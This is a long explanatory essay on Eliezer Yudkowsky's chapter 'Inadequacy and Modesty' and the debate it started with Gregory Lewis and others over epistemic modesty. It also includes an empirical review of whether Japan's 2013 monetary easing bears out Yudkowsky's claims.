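# Yudkowsky's "Inadequacy and Modesty": when an outsider can know better than the experts

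## The chapter's argument: look at incentives before doubting yourself

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book about when a person can reasonably expect to know or do better than the institutions and experts around them. Yudkowsky is a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), went online in late October, and MIRI published the full seven-chapter book on 16 November. The book isn't about AI, as MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) points out, though the institute's staff use its ideas to judge whether a project is promising. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the book's question more bluntly, asking whether it is ever rational to act as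 if you know better than your civilization's leading experts.

Yudkowsky rejects modesty, or modest epistemology, which is the view that you should give your own judgement little or no extra weight when peers or experts disagree with it. He recommends inadequacy analysis instead, which means using people's incentives to predict where a society's institutions will perform well or badly. Someone using this approach who disagrees with an institution starts by asking what its staff stand to gain from being right, rather than asking, as a modest person would, how reliable people like themselves usually are.

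Both sides need words for what you believe before and after you count other people's opinions. Your inside view, or impression, is what you would believe from your own examination of the arguments. It can include other people's reasons, as Michael Aird explains in *Independent impressions* (2021), but not the fact that they hold their opinion. Your all-things-considered view includes that fact too. Deference is adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. Gregory Lewis gives an example in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). You think the bins go out on Thursday, but when you leave the house on Tuesday, all your neighbours' bins are on the street. Your impression is still Thursday, but your all-things-considered view should be Tuesday. The word "impression" goes back to 2008, when the programmer Hal Finney asked a blog's readers to name the idea.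 Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression", according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression*.

An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a given question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely to be. Lewis defends strong modesty, the view that you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally reliable person. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how people in similar cases usually fare, such as warning a relative that most day traders make very little. Some writers also use "outside view" to mean deference, but a commenter on Lewis's essay objected that you can compare a case with similar ones using only your own judgment.

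### Japan, and the reasons for self-doubt

The main example in *Inadequacy and Modesty* began as a footnote. Yudkowsky was writing a report that needed a growth rate for a fully developed country, one that can no longer grow just by importing well-tested innovations. Japan looked like the natural choice, but he left it out because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend, whom he calls "John", read the draft and asked how he could claim to know that. John could think of other explanations for Japan's slump, such as an ageing and shrinking population, few women in paid work, and heavy regulation of product markets. He later added that macroeconomic data are thin and forecasts tend to be poor. John also had a record of catching Yudkowsky's mistakes. He had seen Yudkowsky wrongly endorse Gary Taubes's theories of obesity, and had won money from him by betting that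 AI would improve faster than Yudkowsky expected.

John's question easily becomes a general argument that an amateur is unlikely to be able to spot the Bank of Japan's error and be confident of it, because experienced economists run the bank and trillions of dollars depend on their decisions. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument modest, though he notes that John himself rejects it.

Finney accepted it openly. His essay *Philosophical Majoritarianism* recommends following majority opinion by default on most questions and departing from it only for strong reasons, and he doesn't count your own view seeming sound to you as one. He supports this by modeling opinions as a bell curve, with the average at zero and the truth at a distance *d* from it. Only people between zero and 2*d* are closer to the truth than the average is, so only they would do better to keep their own opinion. They always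 make up less than half of the curve. If the truth lies half a standard deviation from the average, they are about 34% of people, and the other 66% would gain by switching to the average view. For a given *d*, their share shrinks as opinions spread more widely.

The geometry is right, but it is about people in general. It leaves open whether a particular person has grounds for thinking they are in the slice. Finney's answer is overconfidence: too many people think they are. There are also details to settle, and the economist Robin Hanson, in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, promptly asked whether one should take a linear or a geometric average. (Guesses of 1 and 100 average to 50.5 by one method and 10 by the other.)

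In the original study of the Dunning-Kruger effect, as Yudkowsky summarises it, people whose test scores fell in the bottom half thought they had beaten about 60% of test-takers, and people in the top half thought they had beaten about 70%. Feeling that you did well is therefore only weak evidence that you did, because nearly everyone feels that way. A modest person would fall back on the base rate, since half of all people are below average and you can't easily tell that you aren't one of them.

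Yudkowsky considers the central argument for modesty to be an argument from symmetry. If someone says something that seems wrong to you, you may conclude that they reason badly, but they could conclude the same about you. Your disagreement alone is therefore no evidence about which of you reasons better, and the same applies to Yudkowsky and the Bank of Japan. He had heard the argument from an Oxford advocate of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar. In a footnote, he says this person later told him he had misunderstood them, and he advises readers to treat the example with some caution.

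John disowns the reasoning too, so the chapter names few people who hold the view Yudkowsky attacks. Finney is the clearest example, and Yudkowsky calls his position extreme. One early commenter doubted that the description fits even Finney. Yudkowsky keeps describing modesty as agonising self-doubt, but someone like Finney may simply lower his confidence to match the base rate without feeling much about it.

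### What makes a price hard to beat

Yudkowsky's own approach starts from an old joke. Two economists are walking along, and one sees a $20 bill on the ground. The other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. On a quiet street this is silly. Yudkowsky asked twenty people whether they had ever found a $20 bill on the street, and five had, so if you see one you should pick it up. But if the bill has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for several hours, the second economist is probably right, and the bill is fake or glued down. You can see equally well in both places, but at Grand Central many more people have had the chance, and a reason, to take the money.

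The comparison to a dropped bill makes new ideas look a little more promising than they are. As another commenter pointed out, dropped bills are rare, but that doesn't make the one in front of you a fake. The chance that it's real depends on the ratio of real bills to fake ones, and the ratio of good ideas to bad ones is much less favourable.

Economists call a financial market efficient when its prices already reflect what people know, so that you can't predict which way they will move on average. Yudkowsky claims this only for the prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another over the next few months. Firms offer people with physics doctorates millions of dollars to estimate these prices, and pay them much more if they beat the market. The traders soon find out whether they were right, and thousands of them can act on an error without asking anyone's permission. Whoever profits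 from an error also removes it, because buying an underpriced share pushes its price up.

Here Yudkowsky defers completely to the market. If his own reasoning leads him to think Microsoft shares are mispriced, he concludes that his reasoning is wrong. He bases this on facts about the market, not on a low opinion of himself.

### Why one committee is different

Hardly any of this applies to the Bank of Japan. Its governors get no bonus when the economy does better. They learn slowly, if at all, whether a decision was right. John's point about thin data and poor forecasts is a reason to doubt the governors' confidence as well as Yudkowsky's. Nobody else is allowed to set the money supply, so a thousand economists who see a mistake can't fix it. Yudkowsky says that Japan's government pressed the Bank to change its policy and that the Bank refused.

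Hedge funds could trade on their opinion of the Bank, but they couldn't expect to make money that way. A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, and investors already allow for the monetary policy they expect. Suppose a Japanese share would be worth 100 yen under a good policy and 70 under a bad one, and everyone expects the bad policy to continue. The share trades at 70. An investor who fully understands the mistake could sell the share short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less. But if nothing unexpected happens, the investor sells at 70 and buys back at about 70. The investor could profit from knowing in advance that the Bank was about to change its policy, but not from knowing only that the policy is bad. The trading doesn't help Japan either, because it moves share prices without changing the money supply.

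Yudkowsky calls such a mistake inexploitable, meaning that people can see it but can't profit from it or correct it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: Inadequate Equilibria*, explains the idea with house prices. You can't sell a house short, so if a tenth of investors think prices will soar and the rest expect a crash, the optimists keep bidding against each other and the pessimists can't bring the price down. A mistake can therefore be large and widely known and still last for years. This removes a reason for thinking that the Bank of Japan couldn't have been making one, though it doesn't show that the bank was.

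A reader of the chapter asked why the governors held out against the government, since they had nothing to gain from a better policy but nothing obvious to lose from it either. Alexander suggests that the answer is prestige. Central bankers think of tight money as responsible and loose money as reckless, so a banker whose economy collapses gets more blame if money was loose. In Alexander's invented scores, a banker gets +10 for a boom under either policy, but a collapse scores 0 if money was tight and -10 if it was loose.

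Let *p* be the chance of a boom under tight money and *q* the chance under loose money. Tight money is then worth 10*p* to the banker, and loose money is worth 10*q* - 10(1 - *q*) = 20*q* - 10. The banker prefers loose money only if *q* is greater than (1 + *p*)/2. If tight money gives a 30% chance of a boom, loose money has to offer more than 65%. The public, which wants the boom, should prefer loose money once its chance of a boom exceeds 30%. If that chance were 60%, loose money would be twice as likely to work, but the banker would still score 3 for staying tight and 2 for loosening.

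Alexander says he made the scores up, and the 30% is also hypothetical. They illustrate how fear of blame could keep a bad policy in place, but they aren't evidence of what happened inside the Bank. They also support slightly less than he concludes. He writes that everybody, including the bankers, could know that more money was the right policy and still have nothing to gain by switching. That holds if "right" just means the better bet and the bankers are in real doubt about the outcome. A banker who was 95% sure of a boom would score 9 for loose money and would switch.

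### What happened in 2013, and how much Yudkowsky claims

Less than a month after the exchange with John, the policy changed. Shinzo Abe, the newly elected prime minister, had campaigned on monetary policy. Under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank set out to double the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP, which had been trending downward, then grew by 2.3%, and he concludes that the economy had been running that far below capacity for lack of money. Whether the data support him is a separate question. He explains the effect by sticky wages. Employers find it hard to cut pay, so when money is short they cut jobs and output, and new money can restore some of both.

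Yudkowsky concedes that a believer in modesty would call this an unfair test, because governments rarely take an amateur's advice, and when they do, they choose the amateur's most respectable idea. This idea was very respectable, since Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan, Ben Bernanke had written about its errors, and earlier Japanese governments had hinted that it should print more money. A commenter gave the example of someone with fifty policy ideas, of which governments try ten and eight work. That record looks excellent, but thirty of the untried ideas may be ones that any expert could see were stupid.

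In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), Yudkowsky explains that he never worked out a better policy for Japan himself. He believed Scott Sumner, an economist who blogs about monetary policy and whose position many other economists share. He had followed the arguments as well as he could and watched for a while to see whose near-term predictions came true. He argues that picking the right expert in an existing dispute is much easier than becoming one, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. A realistic person might pick sides like this many times, combine other people's dissenting ideas into something that works for themselves about once a year, and add substantially to what their civilization knows perhaps twice in a lifetime, at most. This approach depends mostly on choosing the right experts, and Yudkowsky admits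 that many people who go looking for dissenting experts end up trusting faith healers.

His thesis about institutions is also weaker than it can sound. He argues that we shouldn't be surprised to find the Bank's economists getting it wrong, but not that we should expect them to, and he would have found it unsurprising if they were competent, too. Poor incentives remove the grounds for near-certain trust, so that ordinary evidence of a mistake can matter. Suppose the critics' arguments are four times as likely to look convincing to you if the institution is wrong as if it is right. If you started out giving error a 0.1% chance, as you might with a share price, you should now be at about 0.4% and should go on doubting yourself. If you started at 40%, you should now be at about 73%.

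Starting at 40% everywhere would be a mistake. *Living in an Inadequate World* warns about people who detect a broken system every time they look for one, and Yudkowsky had done it himself. He once lost a $25 bet, made at even odds, that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted. He had been reading attacks on string theory and thought the field might be unsound. He has also trusted doctors both too little and too much. He took a girlfriend's first migraine for possible brain damage while the emergency room stayed calm, and he put up with dandruff for eight years after a dermatologist's cream failed, until he found a shampoo online that worked. He advises judging each case separately and checking the result whenever you can.

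In the second main example in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, Yudkowsky could check whether he was right. His wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that comes back every winter. Using a small lightbox for an hour a day hadn't helped, although sunlight in Chile had. Yudkowsky could find no published study of much brighter indoor light, but he didn't take that as a sign that the idea was bad. He spent about $600 on 130 LED bulbs for their home, and he reports that her symptoms then mostly went away.

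## The case for modesty, and the replies to it

In an essay published in October 2017, within days of Yudkowsky's opening chapter, Lewis argues that strong modesty will make you more accurate on almost any question. His direct remarks on the book are in the comments below the essay.

### Two people and a tree

Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees, looking at one that may be an oak. After they have told each other all their reasons, Adam is 80% sure that it's an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. A bystander, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree but knows that the two are peers. Oliver should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. If they went on to argue about ten thousand trees, he would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always leaning towards Adam.

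Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% as well, since they know everything Oliver knows about how reliable they are. The argument from symmetry applies here too, because each thinks the other has misjudged the leaf shapes, and as peers they are equally likely to be right. Adam also cannot use his study of the leaves to give his own view more weight, because his 80% already reflects that evidence and he would be counting it twice.

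Strong modesty is a demanding version of conciliationism, the view that you should move towards a peer's opinion. In *A Note Concerning Conciliationism and Self-Defeat*, Littlejohn (2014) counts people as peers only if they share our evidence, as Adam and Beatrice do.

Lewis admits that the midpoint is only an approximation, and borrows a counterexample from Finney. Two coins land out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, a friend learns that the second is heads, and each of you reports a 50% chance that both are. You can now both be certain that both are heads, because either of you would have reported 0% if your coin had been tails, but the average of your reports is still 50%. When people have separate evidence, it can make more sense to multiply their odds. Adam's odds are 4 to 1 and Beatrice's are 2 to 3, which multiply to 8 to 3, or about 73%. But Adam and Beatrice have already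 shared their evidence, so averaging suits them better. Neither rule lets Adam give his own opinion extra weight just because it's his.

### Errors that share a cause

The case for averaging gets stronger as more people are included. If people's guesses at the number of sweets in a jar scatter around the true number with a typical error of σ, the average of *n* independent guesses has a typical error of σ/√*n*. Averaging ten guesses cuts the error to about a third, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. Voting works in a similar way. Daoust's *Should Agents Be Immodest?* describes a jury of 99 people who vote without discussing the case. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

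An individual expert is also usually more reliable than you. Lewis compares an amateur to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Once you've read the clock, checking the sundial adds almost no information about the time. His working rule is to find the experts on a question and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, you shouldn't be confident in any answer, even after studying the subject for months.

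This arithmetic assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Lewis knows that they often don't, and for that reason he gives less weight to the number of people who believe in God, but he doesn't work out how much it matters. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of *n* experts is σ√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ). With a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.25, that is about 0.51σ, rather than the 0.1σ it would be if their errors were independent. The hundred are worth about four independent experts, and adding a million more would barely help, because the error can't fall below 0.5σ.

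Bad incentives could produce this kind of correlation. If every central banker fears being blamed for loose money, averaging their opinions cancels out their individual errors but leaves their shared bias towards tight money.

Lewis can still answer that a lone critic may do worse than the group, even if the critic is as skilled as any one of the experts and has completely escaped their shared cause of error. With a correlation of 0.25, the critic's typical error is about 0.87σ, compared with 0.51σ for the group. The critic beats the group only when the correlation exceeds about 0.5. So a field with a serious bias can still be more accurate than someone who has correctly noticed the bias.

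However, the same figures count against giving everyone an equal say. The most accurate way to combine this critic's view with those of the hundred experts gives the critic about a quarter of the weight, whereas equal weighting gives the critic 1 part in 101. Lewis allows for adjustments of this kind, since he would correct for a bias that one group shows and others don't. But the critic needs good grounds for thinking they have escaped the bias before claiming a quarter of the weight.

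### "How are you better?"

Lewis argues that finding a fault in the experts doesn't by itself show that an outsider knows better. If ideology distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics as well. If economists forecast badly, an outsider whose forecasts are no better has only matched them on forecasting, and they still know more economics. Drug companies want favourable results rather than true ones, but favourable results are easier to get for a drug that works. And even if an outsider can show that they are more reliable than a whole profession, other thoughtful outsiders who have studied the question may disagree with them.

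One of his examples is the minimum wage. An introductory economics course seems to give a decisive argument against it, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Yet a poll of 38 American economists found them fairly evenly split on whether a higher minimum would cost low-skilled workers their jobs. They have all taken the introductory course, so they presumably know something the student doesn't.

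If you have an argument that the experts haven't heard, Lewis recommends predicting what they would think after hearing it, allowing for your fondness for your own ideas, and adopting that view. Showing them the argument is better still. He credits the researcher Pablo Stafforini with proposing a bet to settle the matter. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work, and the sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially towards the contrarian's view. Otherwise the contrarian pays it.

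A reader of Aaronson's review made a similar complaint, that Yudkowsky suspects everybody's incentives except his own. Aaronson replied that a great many people think they alone are disinterested, and that some of the interesting ones are right about it in at least a few cases. That can make them worth listening to, especially if you can predict from the topic when they will be right. This is a lower standard than Lewis's, because you can listen to someone without believing them.

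### Who counts as a peer

Yudkowsky replies to modesty in a later chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, where he accepts something close to equal weight for a few people. He once spent about two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, the money and effort that people are reluctant to write off. His colleague Anna Salamon had wanted to find volunteers and improvise, and she still disagreed with him after hearing and understanding his reasons. His lesson failed. He concluded that she was as good as he was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. But he won't extend this to everyone, because a world in which the average person reasoned like Salamon or Bostrom would look very different from ours.

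So Yudkowsky can accept what Lewis says about Adam and Beatrice, but he objects to the further step of assuming that you're average. He thinks modest people get there by following what he calls Rule M. Under Rule M, you judge your reliability only from a very broad group you belong to, such as people who think they reason well, and ignore anything that sets you apart within it. If about a third of the moments in which people believe they're awake are really dreams, then under Rule M you should be a third sure that you're asleep now. Yudkowsky thinks this is absurd, because someone who is awake has plenty of evidence of it, even though dreamers may not be able to tell that they're dreaming. He would likewise count his study of cognitive biases as evidence about his own reasoning, even though a crank could claim to have studied them too.

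Lewis differs from Rule M in giving more weight to people who are better informed or reason better. The difference shows in how each handles religion. When Yudkowsky asked one defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do, he answered "Just no." Lewis puts the probability that God exists at about 10%. He discounts most believers because they didn't reach their belief independently, and philosophers of religion because religious people are more likely to enter that field. Better-informed people tend to be atheists, but enough excellent thinkers are religious that he doesn't go much lower.

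Those adjustments seem reasonable, but they would be hard to make without some opinion about the arguments. Carl Shulman, one of the people Lewis thanks for criticism, argues in the comments that deciding who is your peer on a question takes a lot of knowledge, and that you often can't get it without examining the question itself. If physicists are divided over X, Y and Z, and you happened to meet the arguments for X first, he thinks you should find out why others believe Y and Z, and whether they claim to know something you don't.

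Lewis concedes much of this. Identifying the right experts can start to look like studying the subject, and it gives you more chances to steer towards the answer you wanted. His example is some early astronomers who thought space travel was impossible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but had no expertise in whether a rocket could provide it. You would have to break the problem into parts to see that you were asking the wrong people. He suggests a possible compromise, in which you work out for yourself how the considerations fit together and defer to experts on how much each one counts.

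Another commenter went further and said you could stop treating people as peers if they gave bad reasons on the disputed question itself. He had studied the philosophy of vagueness less than many cleverer philosophers, but he believed he could explain where a popular theory of theirs went wrong. Lewis replied that he should lose confidence in his explanation instead, since otherwise a crank who denies a theorem could conclude from the disagreement that all mathematicians are fools. The commenter answered with a harder case, in which an intelligent person denies something obvious, such as that if *a* is true, then *a* is true. He said everyone agrees that this mistake would be a reason to trust that person less about other questions, and asked why it wouldn't also be a reason to trust them less about this one.

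Lewis replies that when a truth is obvious, you know that nearly everyone else agrees with you, so you aren't relying on your own opinion alone. He admits that his intuitions are unclear without that agreement. The commenter is right that bad reasoning is evidence of unreliability, but this principle is dangerous to use on a contested question, because a crank and a person who has found a real error will both think they are seeing bad reasoning.

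### Should you be modest about modesty?

Strong modesty appears to defeat itself. Lewis finds that only a minority of epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, hold conciliatory views like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to the rest and stop being modest.

He has two answers, and calls both incomplete. The first is that his opponents may mean only that you are entitled to keep your opinion, not that keeping it makes you more accurate. But a modest person would also have to defer about whether accuracy is what matters. The second is that many theories run into trouble when you apply them to themselves, and the ones that escape tend to be less plausible. For instance, you could ignore disagreement altogether, but then you would have to ignore your neighbours' bins. For now he would be modest about everything except modesty itself, which he admits is inelegant.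 *In defence of epistemic modesty [distillation]*, a later summary written with his feedback, leaves out the details as too philosophical for most readers, though one reader raised the objection in the comments.

The philosopher Adam Elga had proposed a similar exemption in 2010. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, thinks this exemption conflicts with the reasons for being modest. In a large survey of philosophers, any two picked at random are likely to disagree on about half of 100 questions. A philosopher who is sure of most of their answers must therefore think they are extremely lucky or exceptionally talented. Someone who exempts modesty must likewise explain how they found the truth about rational belief when so many specialists missed it.

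Christensen's solution is to keep forming beliefs modestly while doubting that modesty is the correct theory. He imagines a student who is 95% sure of her answer to a philosophical puzzle and drops to 75% when she learns that a bit over 70% of specialists agree with her. More experienced students then insist that a rational person relies on their own mind and ignores evidence of their own fallibility. She defers to them and concludes that her 75% is probably irrational. But she keeps it, because she cares more about being right than being rational and expects that ignoring her own fallibility would make her less accurate.

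Christensen then shows that this defence doesn't work for everyone. Suppose the older students also persuade her to measure error as the plain distance between her confidence and the truth, where 1 is true and 0 is false. If she's 75% sure, her expected error is 0.375, but by her own estimate a confidence of 95% would reduce it to 0.275. She can no longer say that her modest belief is the more accurate one.

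Christensen thinks the student doesn't need to. Suppose you do a calculation and then learn that you're short of oxygen, and that people in this state feel clear-headed but get only a sixth of their answers right. You should become much less confident in your answer, and you don't need any theory of rationality or accuracy to see why. Hearing that your belief is "irrational" matters when it is evidence that your thinking has probably gone wrong. The older students' theory gives the student no such evidence about her 75%.

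This lets Lewis drop the exemption and keep the practice, although he would then have to be less confident in recommending it to others. It also doesn't fully support strong modesty, because Christensen defends only the principle that your confidence should reflect evidence of your own fallibility, and leaves open exactly how much weight that evidence deserves.

### Avoiding mistakes, and what a dictator should do

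Yudkowsky says he would take modesty very seriously if he saw a sensible formal theory of it and its advocates outperforming others and accomplishing great things. In *Book Review*, Alexander objects that this is the wrong test, because the purpose of modesty is to avoid serious mistakes. Alexander's father used to attend sales presentations for time-shares and always came home convinced that he should buy one. The family reminded him that everybody who buys a time-share regrets it. Eventually he accepted that he was a typical member of the audience, and he turned time-shares down even though he still found the presentations convincing. Alexander compares Yudkowsky's test to an investment book that recommends always buying shares because nobody ever became a billionaire by not buying them.

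Yudkowsky does avoid some mistakes of this kind, since he trusts share prices over his own judgement. Alexander's father could also have seen from the salespeople's incentives that he should distrust them. But his family had already told him that the salespeople were convincing liars, and the pitch still worked. He needed a reason to set aside an argument he couldn't fault, and Alexander thinks the book offers only vague tips about when to do that. Yudkowsky assumes that his readers reason better than average. Alexander doesn't dispute this, but he compares it to writing a book of advice to buy lots of shares and having it delivered only to Warren Buffett.

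Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky trusted about Japan, is surprisingly modest about his own views. In *Why Bryan Caplan Almost Always Wins His Bets*, Sumner (2016) argues that economists like him should reach their own conclusions independently of the consensus, because that nudges the profession towards the truth. But he thinks an economist who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy, not their own. He recognises that this means holding two levels of belief. His view seems right to him from the inside, but from far enough away he sees no objective reason to prefer it to that of Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate he disagrees with. In an Econlib (2009) discussion of Ben Bernanke's reappointment, a self-described minor crank gave a practical reason for policymakers to follow the consensus. If central banks started listening to cranks, they would be unlikely to pick the rare one who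 was a genius.

One commenter on Lewis's essay found Sumner's position strange, arguing that if there's no objective reason to prefer his view to Krugman's, Sumner should either stop believing it or stop treating Krugman as a peer. Lewis interprets Sumner's view as an impression that Sumner argues for at work but wouldn't bet on. Daoust uses the example of a jury to show why that can be sensible. A juror may trust the majority more than themselves, but the majority is only reliable because each juror votes on their own judgement.

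The blog Nintil replies to Sumner that if everyone assumed someone else had already acted on any good idea, nobody would start a business. But entrepreneurs mostly risk their own money and that of willing investors, while a dictator who is wrong about monetary policy harms a whole country.

Sumner's rule doesn't require a dictator of Japan to side with the Bank of Japan, because the answer it gives depends on whether the consensus that counts is the Bank's or that of its many eminent critics. Lewis calls Japan a weak example for Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky got the argument from a recognised authority.

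### Two claims that Yudkowsky needs

In the comments, a defender of Yudkowsky suggested that the two sides agree about ideal reasoning and disagree about how things work in practice. Lewis agreed, and reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky's position requires. The first is that experts fail fairly often, and badly enough for a reasonable outsider to do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which cases those are. If both claims are true, you can disagree with the experts and expect to be right more often than not. If either is false, Lewis thinks you can still investigate an idea as though it were right, because you might discover something, but that you should believe the experts in the meantime.

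Experts could fail often without outsiders being able to tell where. Suppose the experts are badly wrong in a fifth of fields, and that you notice 80% of those failures but also raise a false alarm in 30% of the sound fields. Out of a hundred fields, you would correctly spot 16 failures and wrongly challenge the experts in 24 sound fields, so 60% of your challenges would be mistaken. To be right in half of your challenges, you would have to cut your false alarm rate to 20%, and you would still need a better answer than the experts' where they had failed.

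## Do the chapter's examples hold up?

Yudkowsky offers Japan as a case where the experts failed and an outsider could tell. He makes four claims: that the Bank of Japan's policy was too tight, that it cost the country trillions of dollars, that the change in 2013 proved this, and that an outsider could have known it beforehand. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, the policy could have been too tight without costing trillions, and the critics could have been right even if the 2013 change didn't prove it.

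### Growth before and after 2013

The proof is the weakest part of the Japan example. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP had been falling, and that it grew by 2.3% once the Bank began creating more money. Barnett (2023) compared this with official data in a LessWrong forum post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Real GDP hadn't been falling, apart from the drop in the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear break in the trend after Kuroda took over the Bank.

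The annual figures in *National Accounts*, from the St. Louis Fed's database, FRED, fit his account. GDP fell 5.9% in 2009, rose 4.1% in 2010, dipped 0.2% in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami struck, then grew 1.6% in 2012 and 2.0% in 2013. Growth averaged 1.4% a year from 2013 to 2017, compared with 1.7% from 2003 to 2007. Statisticians also revise these numbers. An older table from a Japanese labour institute, JILPT's *Gross Domestic Product and Real Economic Growth Rates*, gives 1.7% for 2012 and 1.6% for 2013, which would make the first year of the new policy slightly worse than the year before. You get a falling trend only by including the crisis, since growth averaged -0.2% a year from 2008 to 2012.

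Even a real jump to 2.3% growth wouldn't have proved Yudkowsky's conclusion that the economy had been running 2.3% below capacity, because some of that growth would have happened anyway. If a country was going to grow by 1.4% and grows by 2.3% instead, the new policy explains 0.9 percentage points, and you still don't know how much spare capacity is left.

Yudkowsky's footnote cites a 2017 article as an update, but Barnett found no GDP data in it. The article is mostly about unemployment and the share of prime-age people in the labour force, and he thought the improvement in both looked weak. Inflation also did not settle at the Bank's 2% target before 2022. It jumped in April 2014, but that was almost certainly because the government had raised the consumption tax.

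Barnett doesn't argue that the Bank was wrong to create more money, and he knows of no strong disagreement with Sumner. A reader copied Sumner's response into the discussion. Sumner was sure that the policy had boosted real GDP, but he thought "trillions" seemed excessive. He also thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong, and that if Yudkowsky's evidence was too cursory, so was the critique. He argued that share prices had reacted as if investors expected growth, and that unemployment had fallen well below its level in the 2006 upturn. The working-age population was also pulling the growth trend down, he said, so steady growth could hide an improvement.

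Sumner added, correctly, that growth held up better after the tax rise of 2014 than after one in the 1990s. According to FRED, GDP shrank by 1.8% in 1998 but grew by 0.9% in 2014 and 1.8% in 2015. But Japan also had a financial crisis in the late 1990s, so looser money may not explain the difference.

### How much the new money helped

A graph of GDP can't show what would have happened under the old policy, so economists have tried to estimate it. *Abenomics* (Hausman and Wieland 2014) compares growth in 2013 with what professional forecasters had expected in December 2012, just before Abe took office. Growth was 0.9 points higher than forecast, and estimates from statistical models put the gain as high as 1.7 points. But Abe had also increased government spending, and Hausman and Wieland credit monetary policy with up to one point, mostly through higher consumption. Japan was also still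 rebuilding in early 2013 after the disaster of 2011, which *Is It Abenomics or Post-Disaster Recovery?* tries to correct for.

But a year later, in an update also titled *Abenomics*, Hausman and Wieland (2015) noted that forecasters now expected almost the same GDP over the next five years as they had before the new policy began. Hausman and Wieland put this down partly to weak exports and the consumption tax, so the new money may have been making up for losses elsewhere.

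Studies with more years of data find a small gain. Fujita, Iiboshi and Shintani (2025), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan*, fitted a statistical model to monthly data. To isolate the effect of monetary policy, they used three dates when Kuroda surprised the markets, in April 2013, October 2014 and January 2016. They estimate that the easing raised GDP by 1.0% and inflation by 0.2 percentage points on average.

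In *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025) used the Bank of Japan's own model of the economy to simulate the decade to mid-2023 with interest rates and inflation expectations at the levels they might have had without the policy. Actual GDP was 1.3% to 1.8% higher than in the simulation, and inflation was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points higher. These economists are assessing their own employer's policy, but Fujita and colleagues' estimate isn't far below theirs. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Carrière-Swallow, Kindberg-Hanlon and Smirnov (2025) studied how asset prices moved when the Bank made announcements. In *Macroeconomic Effects and Spillovers from Bank of Japan Unconventional Monetary Policy*, they also find that easing raised activity and lowered unemployment.

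So the earlier policy was probably too tight, in the sense that looser money would have raised output. But a gain of 1% or 2% is much smaller than the turnaround Yudkowsky describes.

### Could the loss have been trillions?

Japan's GDP was $4.6 trillion in 2014, according to JILPT, so $5 trillion is a fair round figure. If for ten years the economy produces 2% less than it could, the loss is 0.02 × $5 trillion × 10, or $1 trillion. At Yudkowsky's figure of 2.3%, the loss is $115 billion a year and would take more than 17 years to reach $2 trillion. The later estimates of the easing's effect, 1.0% to 1.8% of GDP, add up to between $0.5 trillion and $0.9 trillion over a decade.

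The loss therefore reaches "trillions" only if the gap was larger or lasted longer. Official estimates for 2013 showed little or no gap. The IMF put output 0.9% below potential, and the OECD put it 0.1% above. Hausman and Wieland argue that such estimates understate the gap after a long slump, because they treat years of low output as a sign that the economy can't produce more. Between 2008 and 2013, for example, the IMF cut its estimate of Japan's potential output growth in 2009 from 1.7% to 0.3%. Hausman and Wieland used three other methods and got a gap of 4.5% to 10%. That is $225 billion to $500 billion a year, enough to reach $2 trillion in four to nine years.

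This makes "trillions" possible, but only if looser money could have closed most of the gap. Hausman and Wieland thought Japan's stagnation probably had both demand and supply causes, and they didn't expect Abe's programme to close the gap. Sumner makes the more basic objection that, in the long run, the amount of money doesn't affect how much an economy produces. If he's right, the losses should fade as wages and prices adjust, rather than accumulate over decades.

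### Whether Japan really tried the remedy

Some readers defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the critics' prediction remains untested because the Bank never fully took their advice. The critics wanted enough new money to produce inflation, and inflation stayed low. Hausman and Wieland give this some support. In 2013 investors and forecasters expected long-run inflation of only 1% to 1.4%, which suggests they doubted that the Bank would reach its 2% target. Higher expected inflation makes borrowing cheaper by lowering the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation). Hausman and Wieland calculated that real rates would have fallen twice as much if everyone had believed in the target, and they expected that to give GDP another boost of about the same size.

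Barnett answered that an attempt that falls short is still a test. If tight money had been costing trillions, even a partial change should have had a large and visible effect. The defence also weakens Yudkowsky's case, because if Japan never properly tried the remedy, the events of 2013 can't have proved that it works.

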